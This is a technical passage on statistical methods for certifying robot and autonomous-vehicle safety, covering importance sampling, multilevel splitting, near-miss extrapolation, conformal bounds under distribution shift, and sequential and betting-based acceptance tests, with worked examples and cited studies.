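Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Each run gets a weight w, the probability of its conditions in normal operation divided by their probability in the test. The estimate is

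p ≈ (1/N) × (sum of w over the runs with a violation).

Suppose a robot meets a wet floor in 0.1% of runs, falls in 10% of those runs, and never falls on a dry floor. Its violation probability is 1 in 10,000. If the team simulates a wet floor in 10% of runs, falls become 100 times as common. Each wet run then has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and each dry run 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The variance of one weighted outcome is 0.01 × 0.01² − 0.0001², or 9.9 × 10⁻⁷.

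| 10,000 simulated runs | Random | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected falls | 1 | 100 |
| Variance per run | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Standard error, as a share of the true value | 100% | 10% |

Random sampling would need about a million runs to match the weighted estimate.

Suppose the robot also falls in 1 of every 10,000 dry runs, which nobody expected. These falls roughly double the true violation probability, but there is a 41% chance that the 9,000 dry runs contain none. The estimate is then about half the true value, and its standard error still suggests a precision of 10%. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a similar example with three failure regions, in which a search can easily overlook the third and produce a biased estimate.

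Sampling the dangerous conditions more heavily makes such surprises worse. If 99.9% of the simulated floors were wet, each dry run would have a weight of 999, and a single dry fall in 10,000 runs would add 10 percentage points to the estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues prevent this with a defensive mixture in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). They draw a share α of runs from the dangerous conditions and the rest from normal operation, which caps every weight at 1/(1 − α). The test with 10% wet floors is such a mixture, with α close to 0.1.

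Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply to weighted runs. Dietrich and colleagues prove instead that, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. If the 10,000 weighted runs contain 100 wet falls and no dry ones, the 95% bound is 0.11%, about eleven times the estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, which allows for heavily weighted falls that the sample missed. Random sampling with its one expected fall would give a tighter bound, 0.047%. With a million runs each, the bounds are 0.0112% and 0.0118%. The large gain in the precision of the estimate therefore mostly disappears when the team needs a guarantee.

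Dietrich and colleagues used the method to check safe sets that came from simplified models. After a million simulated quadrotor flights, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary counting and a true value of about 1.37%.

### What the search itself costs

Someone has to find the dangerous conditions before sampling them more often. In an early large driving study, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, did this with the cross-entropy method:

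1. Draw conditions from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, such as the worst 1%.
3. Refit the distribution to those runs, weighted by their normal probability.
4. Repeat, then draw new runs for the estimate.

The study simulated a car on a 2 km stretch of highway with five others, whose driving was modeled on recorded traffic. It measured safety by the shortest time to collision. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. For a threshold of 0.14 seconds, the results per million runs were as follows:

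| Sampling | Runs in the estimate | Estimated events | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Random | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The last row leaves out the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. If the team had spent all 600,000 simulations on random runs, the standard error would have been about 4.5, half that of the cross-entropy method. The method did better on a second, camera-based driving policy, because the team could reuse its settings and the search took only 20,000 simulations. Its standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 when the estimate used the same number of random runs.

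Long runs are harder because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. Over 50 steps, a weight of 0.9 at each step gives a run weight of 0.005, while 1.1 at each step gives 117. Delecki et al. address this by choosing each disturbance according to the robot's current state. He et al. choose terrain for the Go2 in a similar way, and return to random terrain when a run's weight gets too low.

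He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials on a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy and 3.7% (95% interval 1.3% to 6.6%) for an improved system. These were task failures, not safety violations. The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials provided only about as much statistical information as 12 equally weighted ones. The interval comes from resampling the observed trials, so it can't account for a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in them. The same learned risk score chose the trials and decided when the improved policy took over, so a scene it wrongly rated as safe would get little testing, and the improved policy wouldn't take over there.

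### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare violation through a series of less rare steps. Suppose a robot's trunk must stay above a height limit. The team could proceed like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random runs and find the margin that the worst 100 fell below, say 8 cm.
2. Start from those 100, change their conditions slightly, and keep a change only if the margin stays below 8 cm. Continue until there are 1,000 runs below 8 cm.
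3. Find the margin that the worst 100 of these fell below, say 5 cm, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The violation probability is the product of the shares at each level. Four levels with a share of 10% each give 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the runs at each level were independent, about 4,000 runs would give a relative standard error of 19%. Random sampling would need about 280,000 runs to reach the same error. Runs that start from the same survivors are correlated, so the real error is larger than 19%.

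*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) describes setting the levels so that a share of between 0.1 and 0.3 of the runs at each level reaches the next. The number of runs needed then grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p, where p is the probability of a violation, as *SCARCE* (2026) explains. However, the margin has to shrink gradually before a violation. If a robot walks with an 8 cm margin until a motor cuts out, the levels lead the search toward stumbles and away from motor failures. The method also belongs in simulation, since nobody can reproduce a real robot's near-fall closely enough to vary it slightly.

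### Replaying simulated failures on hardware

All these searches find failures in simulation. To learn whether the failures are real, a team can replay a few on a gantry. It groups the simulated failures by cause and picks one or two from each group, along with some near misses and some clearly safe runs. Because the hardware will never match the simulated conditions exactly, the team then repeats each case in simulation with small changes and sets aside failures that vanish. On the gantry, it can reproduce commands, payloads and sensor errors fairly well, but pushes need equipment such as a pneumatic ram. After the hardware tests, the team simulates each case again under the conditions the robot actually met.

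| Simulator | Robot | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | Violation | The weakness is real |
| Violation | No violation | The simulator is pessimistic, the line helped, or the conditions didn't match |
| No violation | Violation | The simulator lacks a hazard, so its clean runs in similar conditions count for little |
| No violation | No violation | Agreement, but weak evidence if the case was easy |

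Shi and colleagues attacked the controller that ANYmal had used on a mission in an underground robotics competition. Their adversary gave the controller awkward speed commands and falsified its estimate of the robot's tilt. The robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware with tilt errors of up to 3°, but stayed up in both with errors of up to 2°. The team stopped the hardware run early to protect the robot, so the fall itself was not observed and counts as a censored outcome. Motion-capture data showed that real tilt errors reach almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, so errors of that size are realistic, but a sequence of them timed to topple the robot may be far rarer.

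The simulator may also fail to reproduce a real fall. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the humanoid Digit couldn't walk backward on hardware, and none of the simulator settings tested made the simulated robot fall the same way. A search in that simulator would probably have missed the problem.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest published comparison of simulated and physical tests, using a car. The team simulated 1,294 right turns past a hesitating pedestrian, and the car came too close in 2% of them. They then repeated seven of these cases on a test track with a dummy, for a total of 23 runs. Five of the 8 runs that repeated simulated failures were unsafe, including a collision, as was 1 of the 15 that repeated safe simulations.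 In that one, the car passed within 1.94 m of the dummy (measured from the car's center), although the simulated distance was 5.85 m. Setting up took eight people about four hours, and each run took another 10 to 15 minutes.

### Hard tests and the violation probability

In the track test, 6 of 23 runs (26%) were unsafe. The team picked the cases by eye from a plot, so this percentage doesn't measure how often the car would come too close in use. A hand-picked set of hard tests can't be used to estimate the probability of a violation unless its sampling weights are known, and cases that had no chance of being selected can't be weighted at all.

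Random selection within groups would have fixed this. If Fremont and colleagues had drawn cases at random from the 2% of unsafe simulations and the 98% of safe ones, and seen the same results, the estimate would be

0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 = 7.8%.

Most of that comes from the one unsafe run in the "safe" group. Replaying simulated failures works well for finding faults to repair, but a team that wants to estimate the probability of failure has to use most of its hardware runs on cases that look safe.

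### Extrapolating from near misses

A near miss is a run whose margin was small but still positive. A count of near misses doesn't by itself give the probability of a crash, as the traffic-safety review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains. Extreme value theory fills the gap by fitting a curve to the smallest margins and extending it past zero. In its most common form, if a share s of runs have margins below a threshold u, then

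P(violation) ≈ s × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. The tail ends at a finite value if ξ is negative, shrinks exponentially if ξ is zero, and shrinks more slowly than exponentially if ξ is positive.

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 hardware runs without a violation, and 50 of them have margins below 3 cm, on average 0.8 cm below. With ξ = −0.2, matching that average requires σ = 0.96 cm, and the violation probability is 0.05 × 0.375⁵, or 0.037%. Other shapes that match the same average give different answers:

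| Shape ξ | Violation probability |
| --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.037% |
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.2 | 0.18% |

With 50 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11, so an estimate of −0.2 is compatible with values from about −0.4 to 0. The data are therefore consistent both with violations being impossible and with a violation rate of one run in 850. Counting violations gives an upper bound of 0.3% without any assumption about the tail.

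Traffic researchers have far more data than robot testers do. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used the shortest time to collision for each pair of vehicles that Waymo's sensors recorded, but still warns that the fit needs an adequate sample. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) found a negative shape parameter at city intersections, and that speed dominated near misses between vehicles, while clearance, braking and steering mattered more for near misses with roadside structures. A robot's stumbles and collisions probably need separate fits for the same reason.

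The most serious objection to extrapolating from near misses is that some failures don't produce any. If a knee motor overheats after twenty minutes and shuts down, the trunk may have kept an 8 cm margin until that moment. The tail of a curve fitted to those margins wouldn't account for the fall, however well the curve fits the data. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes worn joints and actuator faults as failures that a robot can't easily detect or avoid in real time.

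A team can give each known hazard its own margin, such as the motor's temperature limit minus its highest temperature in the run, and add the estimated probabilities of violation. In *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, Cavadas (2018) used separate measures for head-on and rear-end collisions and modeled them jointly. The motor's margin works only if the team logged its temperature and the runs were long enough to heat it.

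## When the robot meets conditions that the trials did not sample

Every bound so far applies only to the conditions that the team sampled. After release, the robot may walk on a new floor, carry heavier loads, wear out its gears or meet people who have learned how it moves. Such a change, called a distribution shift, can make a bound false without the robot's own estimates showing it.

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) tests error bounds for a neural network that estimates a satellite's orientation from images for spacecraft navigation. Dolgov used 1,000 synthetic images to set bounds that would cover 90% of the errors, and they kept that coverage on new synthetic images. On photographs of a physical mockup, they covered 21–38% of the errors under diffuse light and 9–15% under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. The distances to the satellite were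 similar in all the image sets, so the difference in coverage came from the images' appearance.

### How a shift shows in the logs

Logs can reveal many shifts before the first violation, if the team kept the same signals from the test runs for comparison.

| Change | Likely signal | Typical timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New floor | Loaded feet slide | Starts and stops at a particular place |
| Heavier payload | Motors draw more current for the same motion | Starts when the robot picks something up |
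| Low battery | Voltage sags and motors can't reach the commanded speed | Ends when the robot recharges |
| Worn gears | Joints have more play when they reverse direction | Grows over weeks or months |
| People who react | Their paths differ from the predictions while the robot's own signals stay normal | Follows a policy update, or grows as people get used to the robot |

Some of these signals have more than one possible cause. A slippery floor and a weak battery can both make a robot move slower than commanded, so the log needs to record foot slip and voltage on the same clock to distinguish the two causes.

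### Bounds from simulated runs

Vincent and colleagues explain most clearly how much a shift weakens a bound. They simulate a policy n times and score each run, with higher scores being worse. Their basic bounds assume that the runs are independent and the simulator is exact, and they acknowledge that neither ever holds exactly.

For the violation probability, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound. For the value at risk at level τ, they sort the costs and take the k-th smallest, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

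B(k − 1; n, τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here B(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. With 59 runs, τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the bound is the largest cost observed in those runs.

Conditional value at risk also needs C, the highest cost that any run could have. The method assumes that the sample may have missed a share η = √(ln(1/δ)/2n) of the worst outcomes, and gives that share the cost C. The highest observed costs fill the rest of the tail:

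bound = [ηC + (k/n − η − τ)J₍ₖ₎ + (J₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + J₍ₙ₎)/n] / (1 − τ).

J₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest cost, and k is now the smallest integer for which k/n is at least η + τ. Setting τ to zero gives a bound on the expected cost.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose a robot's trunk can end up at most 20 cm below its limit, and the nine lowest margins in 299 runs are all 2 cm. At 95% confidence, η is 7.1%, and the bound on the average loss over the worst 10% of runs is 13.6 cm below the limit, even though the trunk stayed at least 2 cm above the limit in every run.

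Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds on simulated robots, using 100 runs for each bound and repeating the calculation 1,000 times. All four types of bound held at least as often as stated. The bounds on violation probability and value at risk were fairly tight, while the other two were loose.

### A shift of one percentage point

Let Δ be the largest possible drop in the share of runs at or below any given cost when the robot moves from the simulator to the real world. If each run is either clean or a violation, the probability of a violation can rise by at most Δ. The same formulas apply to a move from hardware trials to everyday use. Total variation distance is always at least Δ, so an upper bound on that distance also bounds Δ.

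Suppose a robot completes 299 clean runs on dry floors, but 1% of its runs in use are on wet floors. That changes the distribution by at most one percentage point in total variation. The robot might fall in every wet run, so the 95% upper bound on its violation probability rises from 1.0% to 2.0%. The general formula for the widened bound is the largest p that satisfies

B(k; n, p − Δ) ≥ δ,

where k is the number of violations in the trials. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound plus Δ.

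If the team keeps the original 1.0% bound, its confidence level can fall sharply. Let p be the violation probability in the trials and m the smallest count for which B(m; n, p + Δ) is at least δ. The chance that the reported bound is false can be as high as B(m − 1; n, p). For the robots below, m is 1, so that value is the chance that none of the 299 runs has a violation.

| Violation probability in trials | Violation probability in use | Chance that the robot passes |
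| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 22% |

All three robots exceed the 1% limit in use, and the test was supposed to pass such robots at most 5% of the time. The team can't tell which row applies because it doesn't know p, which the test was meant to bound.

If Δ is one percentage point, no number of clean runs can support a claim that the violation probability is at most 1%, because the shift in conditions alone could add that much. If Δ is half a point, the trials must show a violation probability of at most 0.5%, which takes 598 clean runs.

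For the value at risk, the team replaces τ with τ + Δ. Using the largest cost as a 95% bound takes 74 runs instead of 59. With only 59 runs, confidence drops from 95% to 91%. For the conditional value at risk, the team adds Δ to η, which raises the bound from 13.6 cm to 15.8 cm. Without this correction, the chance of error grows from δ to e^(−2n(η−Δ)²), so confidence falls from 95% to 89%. Confidence falls less for a loose bound because it already contains slack, but Vincent and colleagues advise widening a tight bound by a stated amount instead of relying on a loose one.

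The widened bounds were tested in simulation by changing how much the robot's starting state varied. The bounds kept their stated confidence whenever the failure probability rose by no more than Δ. The tests did not include a physical robot.

### Reweighting for a known change

Adding Δ assumes the worst about every changed run. A team that knows how the conditions changed can be more precise by using weighted conformal prediction. This method weights each past error, as importance sampling does, by the probability of its conditions in use divided by their probability in the trials. The gap is the smallest error for which errors up to that size make up at least 95% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the next run.

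Suppose 10 of 100 paired runs were on ramps, but 30% of runs in use will be. Each ramp error gets a weight of 3 (30/10), and each flat-floor error gets a weight of 0.78 (70/90). The gap for 95% average coverage is the fifth-largest error without weights. With weights, the gap for the next ramp run is the largest error if that error came from a ramp.

*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the weights are known. The guarantee also requires that the relationship between conditions and errors stay the same, and that the trials included every condition the robot meets in use. Weighting can therefore correct for a robot that meets ramps more often than it did in the trials, but not for a worn robot that now slips on the same ramps.

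Rare conditions cause trouble even when the trials could have included them. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere, which corresponds to a condition that makes up about 0.05% of trials and 1% of use. Under bounds that scale with the largest weight, the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller, so 299 runs would count as 14. Those 299 runs would also have an 86% chance of missing the condition.

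The team usually has to estimate the weights. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) does this with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove bounds on the resulting risk. These bounds depend on the error in the weights and on any change in the relationship between conditions and outcomes. That error and that change are both hard to measure for a robot with cameras and dozens of joints.

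### Guarding against an unknown change of limited size

Robust conformal prediction needs only a limit on the size of the shift. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cover every distribution within a chosen f-divergence of the calibration distribution. The f-divergences are a family of measures that includes total variation. For total variation, they add the limit to the coverage target. To keep 95% average coverage under a shift of one percentage point, they calibrate for 96%, which takes at least 24 runs instead of 19. A five-point shift raises the target to 100%, which no finite gap can guarantee.

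Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on the altitude of a simulated F-16 aircraft. They increased the standard deviation of the random noise from 3 feet to 3.5 feet and set a total variation limit of 0.142 to cover the change. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its 80% coverage target, while the robust version met it. This seemingly small change in noise required a limit of about 14 percentage points, so a limit of one point is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right limit is often unknown in practice.

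Some shifts change every run slightly instead of changing a few runs completely. If worn foot rubber adds at most 1 cm to any error, the team can add 1 cm to the gap, following *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) handles both kinds of shift together. If wear adds up to 1 cm to any error and 1% of runs also change arbitrarily, the team would calibrate for 96% and then add 1 cm.

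### Correcting the bound during use

Adaptive conformal prediction, introduced by Gibbs and Candès, needs no limit on the shift. After each run, it updates the miss rate that it uses to choose the next gap:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the gap and 0 otherwise. With α and γ both 0.05, one miss lowers the rate used for the next run from 5% to 0.25%, which widens the gap. The rate returns to 5% after 19 runs without a miss.

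The method needs the true error after each run, which is easy to obtain for joint angles but not for a satellite's orientation, as Dolgov points out. It also guarantees only the average miss rate over time. With these settings, the share of misses after T runs is within 20/T of the target, so guaranteeing a share within one percentage point takes 2,000 runs. All the misses could still occur on wet floors. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, object that a time average does not ensure safety at each moment.

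Rahaman and colleagues link the bound to something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial data for the observed density, and a robust margin allows for errors in the model. A team using the method must know which quantity matters and how wrong the model could be. Rahaman and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

A simpler way to adapt is to calibrate only on recent data. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026) use a sliding window of data from a seven-joint Franka arm. Their method compares the measured acceleration with the model's prediction a thousand times a second and calculates how fast the difference is changing. A high quantile of the rates in the window sets the safety filter's allowance for disturbances. The guarantee assumes that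 these rates are exchangeable.

Values one millisecond apart are clearly related, but this may not be the main problem. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) shows that conformal prediction loses little coverage on a stationary series, one whose statistical behavior stays constant, if the series has a short memory compared with the calibration set. In the paper's example, the loss grows roughly as t/n, where t is the length of the memory and n is the number of values. If each disturbance affects the next 20 ms and the window holds 1,000 values, the loss is on the order of 2 percentage points.

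Slow changes, such as a motor warming up over an hour, are harder to handle because they might produce very strong dependence over time. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows that such dependence can change the shape of the distribution of observed coverage, so the usual error bars may not apply.

A sudden change breaks the assumption. When Liu and colleagues attached a partly filled water bottle to the moving arm, the disturbance began to vary much more. Suppose every value after such a change is larger than every value before it. With 90% coverage and a window of 1,000 values, about 100 new values must arrive before the bound rises into their range. At 1,000 values per second, that takes 0.1 seconds, during which a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm. Liu and colleagues don't state the length of their window, so the delay on their arm is unknown.

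Their 90% guarantee also applies to each time step rather than to a whole run, so it allows about 100 misses a second. In the hardware safety test, the adaptive filter kept the arm behind a virtual wall, while a conventional filter let the arm cross it. This is useful evidence for the controller, but the disturbance in that test came mainly from errors in the arm's model, not from a sudden new payload.

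### Extrapolating along a physical parameter

If the new conditions differ from the trials in one measurable quantity, the team may be able to put an upper bound on how fast safety gets worse. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much an outcome can change per unit of that quantity. If each extra kilogram of payload reduces a robot's margin by at most 0.8 cm, a robot with a 3 cm margin at 2 kg has at least 2.2 cm at 3 kg.

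Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, apply this idea to a policy that infers its surroundings from recent experience. They prove that

expected cost in use ≤ d + Le,

where d is the cost limit that the policy met in training and e is the average error in the inferred description. The policy acts cautiously at first and relaxes as e shrinks. In simulated environments outside the training range, its average cost was 8.9 against a limit of 10, compared with 35.9 for ordinary domain randomization.

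Han and Feng calibrate L and e in simulation, so a simulator that misses the real hazard can give the wrong values for both. They also assume a fixed environment and leave detecting sudden changes, such as a dry road turning icy, to future work. Contact makes L hard to bound for a walking robot, because a foot may grip well until friction falls slightly below what the gait needs, and then slide.

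Another difficulty is that a change in the robot's policy can change how people behave around it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They aimed for a safety zone that contained the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. When they recalibrated the zone after each policy update without allowing for the pedestrian's reaction to the next update, coverage fell to near zero in early rounds.

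The correction enlarges the zone in proportion to how much the policy changes, and it kept coverage at the target level. To use it, a team must know how strongly people can react to a given change in the robot's commands. Datasheets don't list that constant, and it may differ between a trained warehouse worker and a child.

### When nobody knows the size of the shift

The corrections for an unknown change depend on a number that describes the new conditions, where the team hasn't tested the robot. Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing their number, Δ, from past experience or estimating it by comparing simulated and real runs. Estimating it precisely takes more runs than repeating the test in the new conditions. By the formula that gives η, estimating the new cost distribution to within one percentage point takes about 15,000 runs. Repeating the test takes 299 runs without a violation for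 a 1% limit.

New paired runs can still reveal large shifts. Suppose the simulator's error exceeded the gap in at most 5% of earlier runs, and the team makes 20 new pairs and flags a shift if four or more errors exceed the gap. Without a shift, this check would raise a false alarm only 1.6% of the time. It would detect a rise in the true share to 30% about 89% of the time, but a rise to 10% only 13% of the time. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that Δ is small.

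It is more practical to restrict the conditions in which the robot may work. The team lists the permitted floors, payloads, battery levels and hours of gear use, and the robot does not start outside them. The share of runs that still take place outside these limits then caps how much forbidden conditions can contribute to the shift, and the team can measure this share without waiting for a safety violation. If 2 of 5,000 logged runs were outside the limits, the 95% upper bound on that share is 0.13%. Adding this to the 1.0% bound gives a total of 1.13%, with at least 90% confidence.

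This calculation assumes that the permitted conditions occur in the same proportions as in the trials. If the conditions are three types of floor, the team can avoid that assumption by testing each one separately. After 408 clean runs on each floor, the team has 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1% on all three, and therefore in any mix of them. The 1,224 runs are expensive, and they don't protect against changes that the robot can't sense, such as a thin film of oil.

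Monitoring after release is therefore also necessary, and margins can give an early warning. Suppose the team compares the margins from the 299 trial runs with those from the first 299 runs in use. If nothing has changed, the chance that the five lowest margins all come from use is about 3%. This check works without any violations or an estimate of Δ, but it misses failures that occur without a near miss.

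The team should decide before release what will suspend or end the claim. Here is one possible rule for a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a month under a 1% limit.

| Event in the logs | Action |
| --- | --- |
| The five lowest margins all come from use | Investigate, and make new paired runs |
| The robot starts a run outside the permitted conditions | Suspend use in those conditions and repair the check |
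| A violation has a cause that the trials didn't include | Suspend the claim for all conditions with that cause |
| 16 or more violations occur in a month | Withdraw the claim |

A fleet exactly at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of reaching 16 violations in a month, and one at 2% has about an 85% chance. But over a year of monthly checks, the fleet at the limit has about a 45% chance of at least one false withdrawal, so the rule must also allow for repeated checks. Someone outside the development team should apply the rule. Restoring the claim requires a new test in the conditions the robot now meets.

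A threshold of 16 may be reasonable for dropped parcels, but it is far too high for violations that can injure someone. The team should stop the fleet after the first such violation and not restart it until they understand the cause.

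## Repeated tests, stopping early and new versions of the policy

Monthly checks on a fleet sometimes lead a team to withdraw a sound claim by chance. Repeating an acceptance test carries the opposite risk, because a robot that violates its constraint too often gets more chances to pass. A robot that violates its constraint in 5% of runs passes a test of 59 clean runs only 4.8% of the time. If the team may try five times, the robot passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵, or 22%. With ten attempts, the figure is 39%.

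If a team restarts its count of violation-free runs after every violation, almost any robot will eventually pass. A robot with a 5% violation rate takes about 390 runs on average to complete 59 in a row without a violation, and one with a 10% rate takes about 5,000.

Extending a test after a violation also raises the false acceptance rate, though less visibly. The 93-run extension alone brings it to 7.5%, and the further options of 124 runs with two violations and 153 with three raise it to 10.6%. Statisticians call this optional stopping, because the results determine when the test ends. Barnard's test, for example, is designed to compare two success rates after a fixed number of trials. When Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) applied it after every trial to simulated data in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, its false positive rate rose above the 5% limit.

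The team may always stop early to fail a robot, since that can't cause a false acceptance. To give the robot a second chance to pass, the team can split δ between the two chances before the first run. With 2.5% for each, the robot passes a 5% limit with no violations in 72 runs, or with one violation in 110 runs.

### Picking the best of several policies

Testing ten policies once each carries the same risk of a false pass as testing one policy ten times. If each of the ten has a violation probability of 5%, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes the 59-run test.

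The risk is easier to miss when the team uses a pilot to choose the policy. Suppose it runs each of the ten policies 20 times, picks one with no violations, and gives it 39 more runs to reach 59. There is a 99% chance that at least one policy completes its pilot without a violation, and the false acceptance rate is about 13%. The team can avoid this by discarding the pilot runs and giving the chosen policy 59 new ones.

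If the team may accept several policies, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of policies. With five policies and a total δ of 5%, each gets 1% and needs 90 clean runs. Holm's procedure needs fewer runs because, when a policy passes, its share of δ is divided among the remaining policies. The second policy to pass then needs 86 clean runs, and the next three need 80, 72 and 59. If all five pass, the total falls from 450 runs to 387.

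Once the first policy passes, its share of δ can be used again for a later test. If the policy deserved to pass, its test made no error and the share is still available. If it didn't, the team has already made the false acceptance that δ was meant to limit, and a second one doesn't change the probability of making at least one.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of recycling to rank policies by average performance. Ranking 15 policies involves 105 pairwise comparisons, so splitting the allowed error evenly leaves very little for each. For four robot-arm policies, the method needed about half as many hardware trials as Bonferroni. In artificial data with up to 5,000 trials per policy, recycling saved 37% of trials with ten policies but only 8% with five. Poor prior information about the ranking can waste trials, but it doesn't invalidate the result.

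### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets a team check the result after every run. The team names two violation probabilities, one that is unacceptable and one that it hopes the robot has. For a 5% limit and a hoped-for rate of 1%, the test tracks the ratio

L = (probability of the results at 1%) / (probability of the results at 5%).

L starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042), and each violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 (0.2). The robot passes when L reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a δ of 5%.

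The proof takes only a few lines. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is at least 20 times as probable at 1% as at 5%. Adding up all those sequences gives

P(pass at 5%) ≤ P(pass at 1%) / 20 ≤ 1/20.

The same argument works in the other direction. If the team fails the robot when L drops to 0.1, a robot with a true rate of 1% fails the test at most 10% of the time.

A robot with no violations passes after 73 runs. Each violation raises the number of clean runs needed by about 39, so the robot passes at run 113 if it has had one violation and at run 153 if it has had two. It fails if its second violation comes by run 24 or its third by run 64.

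A robot with a true violation rate of 1% passes about 94% of the time, after about 110 runs on average. A fixed-length test with nearly the same power takes 153 runs and allows three violations. A robot with a rate of 5% gets a decision after about 60 runs on average. As Snyder and colleagues recount, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is 1% or 5%. If the rate is in between, such as 2.5%, a decision can take many more runs.

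### Betting against the limit

The ratio L behaves like a gambler's money. Someone who doubts that the violation probability is as high as m starts with 1 unit of capital and bets before each run that it will be clean. If Y is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean run, the capital after run n is

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ)).

The bet λₙ can range from 0 to 1/(1 − m) and may depend on earlier runs but not on run n. If the true violation probability is m or higher, the average multiplier on each run is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this means that if the capital reaches 20, either the violation probability is below m or an event with a probability of at most 5% has occurred.

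The word "ever" means the team can check the results after every run and stop whenever it likes. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this game into a general method for bounding the average of any score between 0 and 1, including a rescaled safety margin.

Wald's test is the same game with a constant bet. For m = 5%, a λ of 0.842 gives its multipliers of 1.042 and 0.2. Here is one possible sequence with a violation in run 41:

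| Runs so far | Violations | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 | 5.21 |
| 41 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 60 | 1 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 1 | 11.87 |
| 113 | 1 | 20.28 |

The 59-run test is also a betting test, with λ at its maximum, so all the capital is at stake on every run. Each clean run multiplies the capital by 1/0.95, and 59 of them bring it to 20.6. One violation brings it to zero, and no later run can restore it, even if the team switches to a smaller bet. Using a smaller bet from the start takes 73 clean runs instead of 59, but the capital can recover after a violation.

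To get an anytime-valid bound instead of a pass-or-fail result, the team plays the game for every possible m at once. The bound is the largest m for which the capital is still below 1/δ. After 200 runs with one violation, bets designed for a true rate of 1% give a bound of 3.0%. Clopper-Pearson gives 2.35%, but that bound is valid only if the team fixed the number of runs at 200 in advance.

### Comparing two robot policies

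Snyder and colleagues apply sequential testing to another question, whether a new policy succeeds more often than an old one. Their method, STEP, requires a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, it calculates which combinations of successes are convincing enough to stop at each point, spreading the allowed error evenly over the planned trials.

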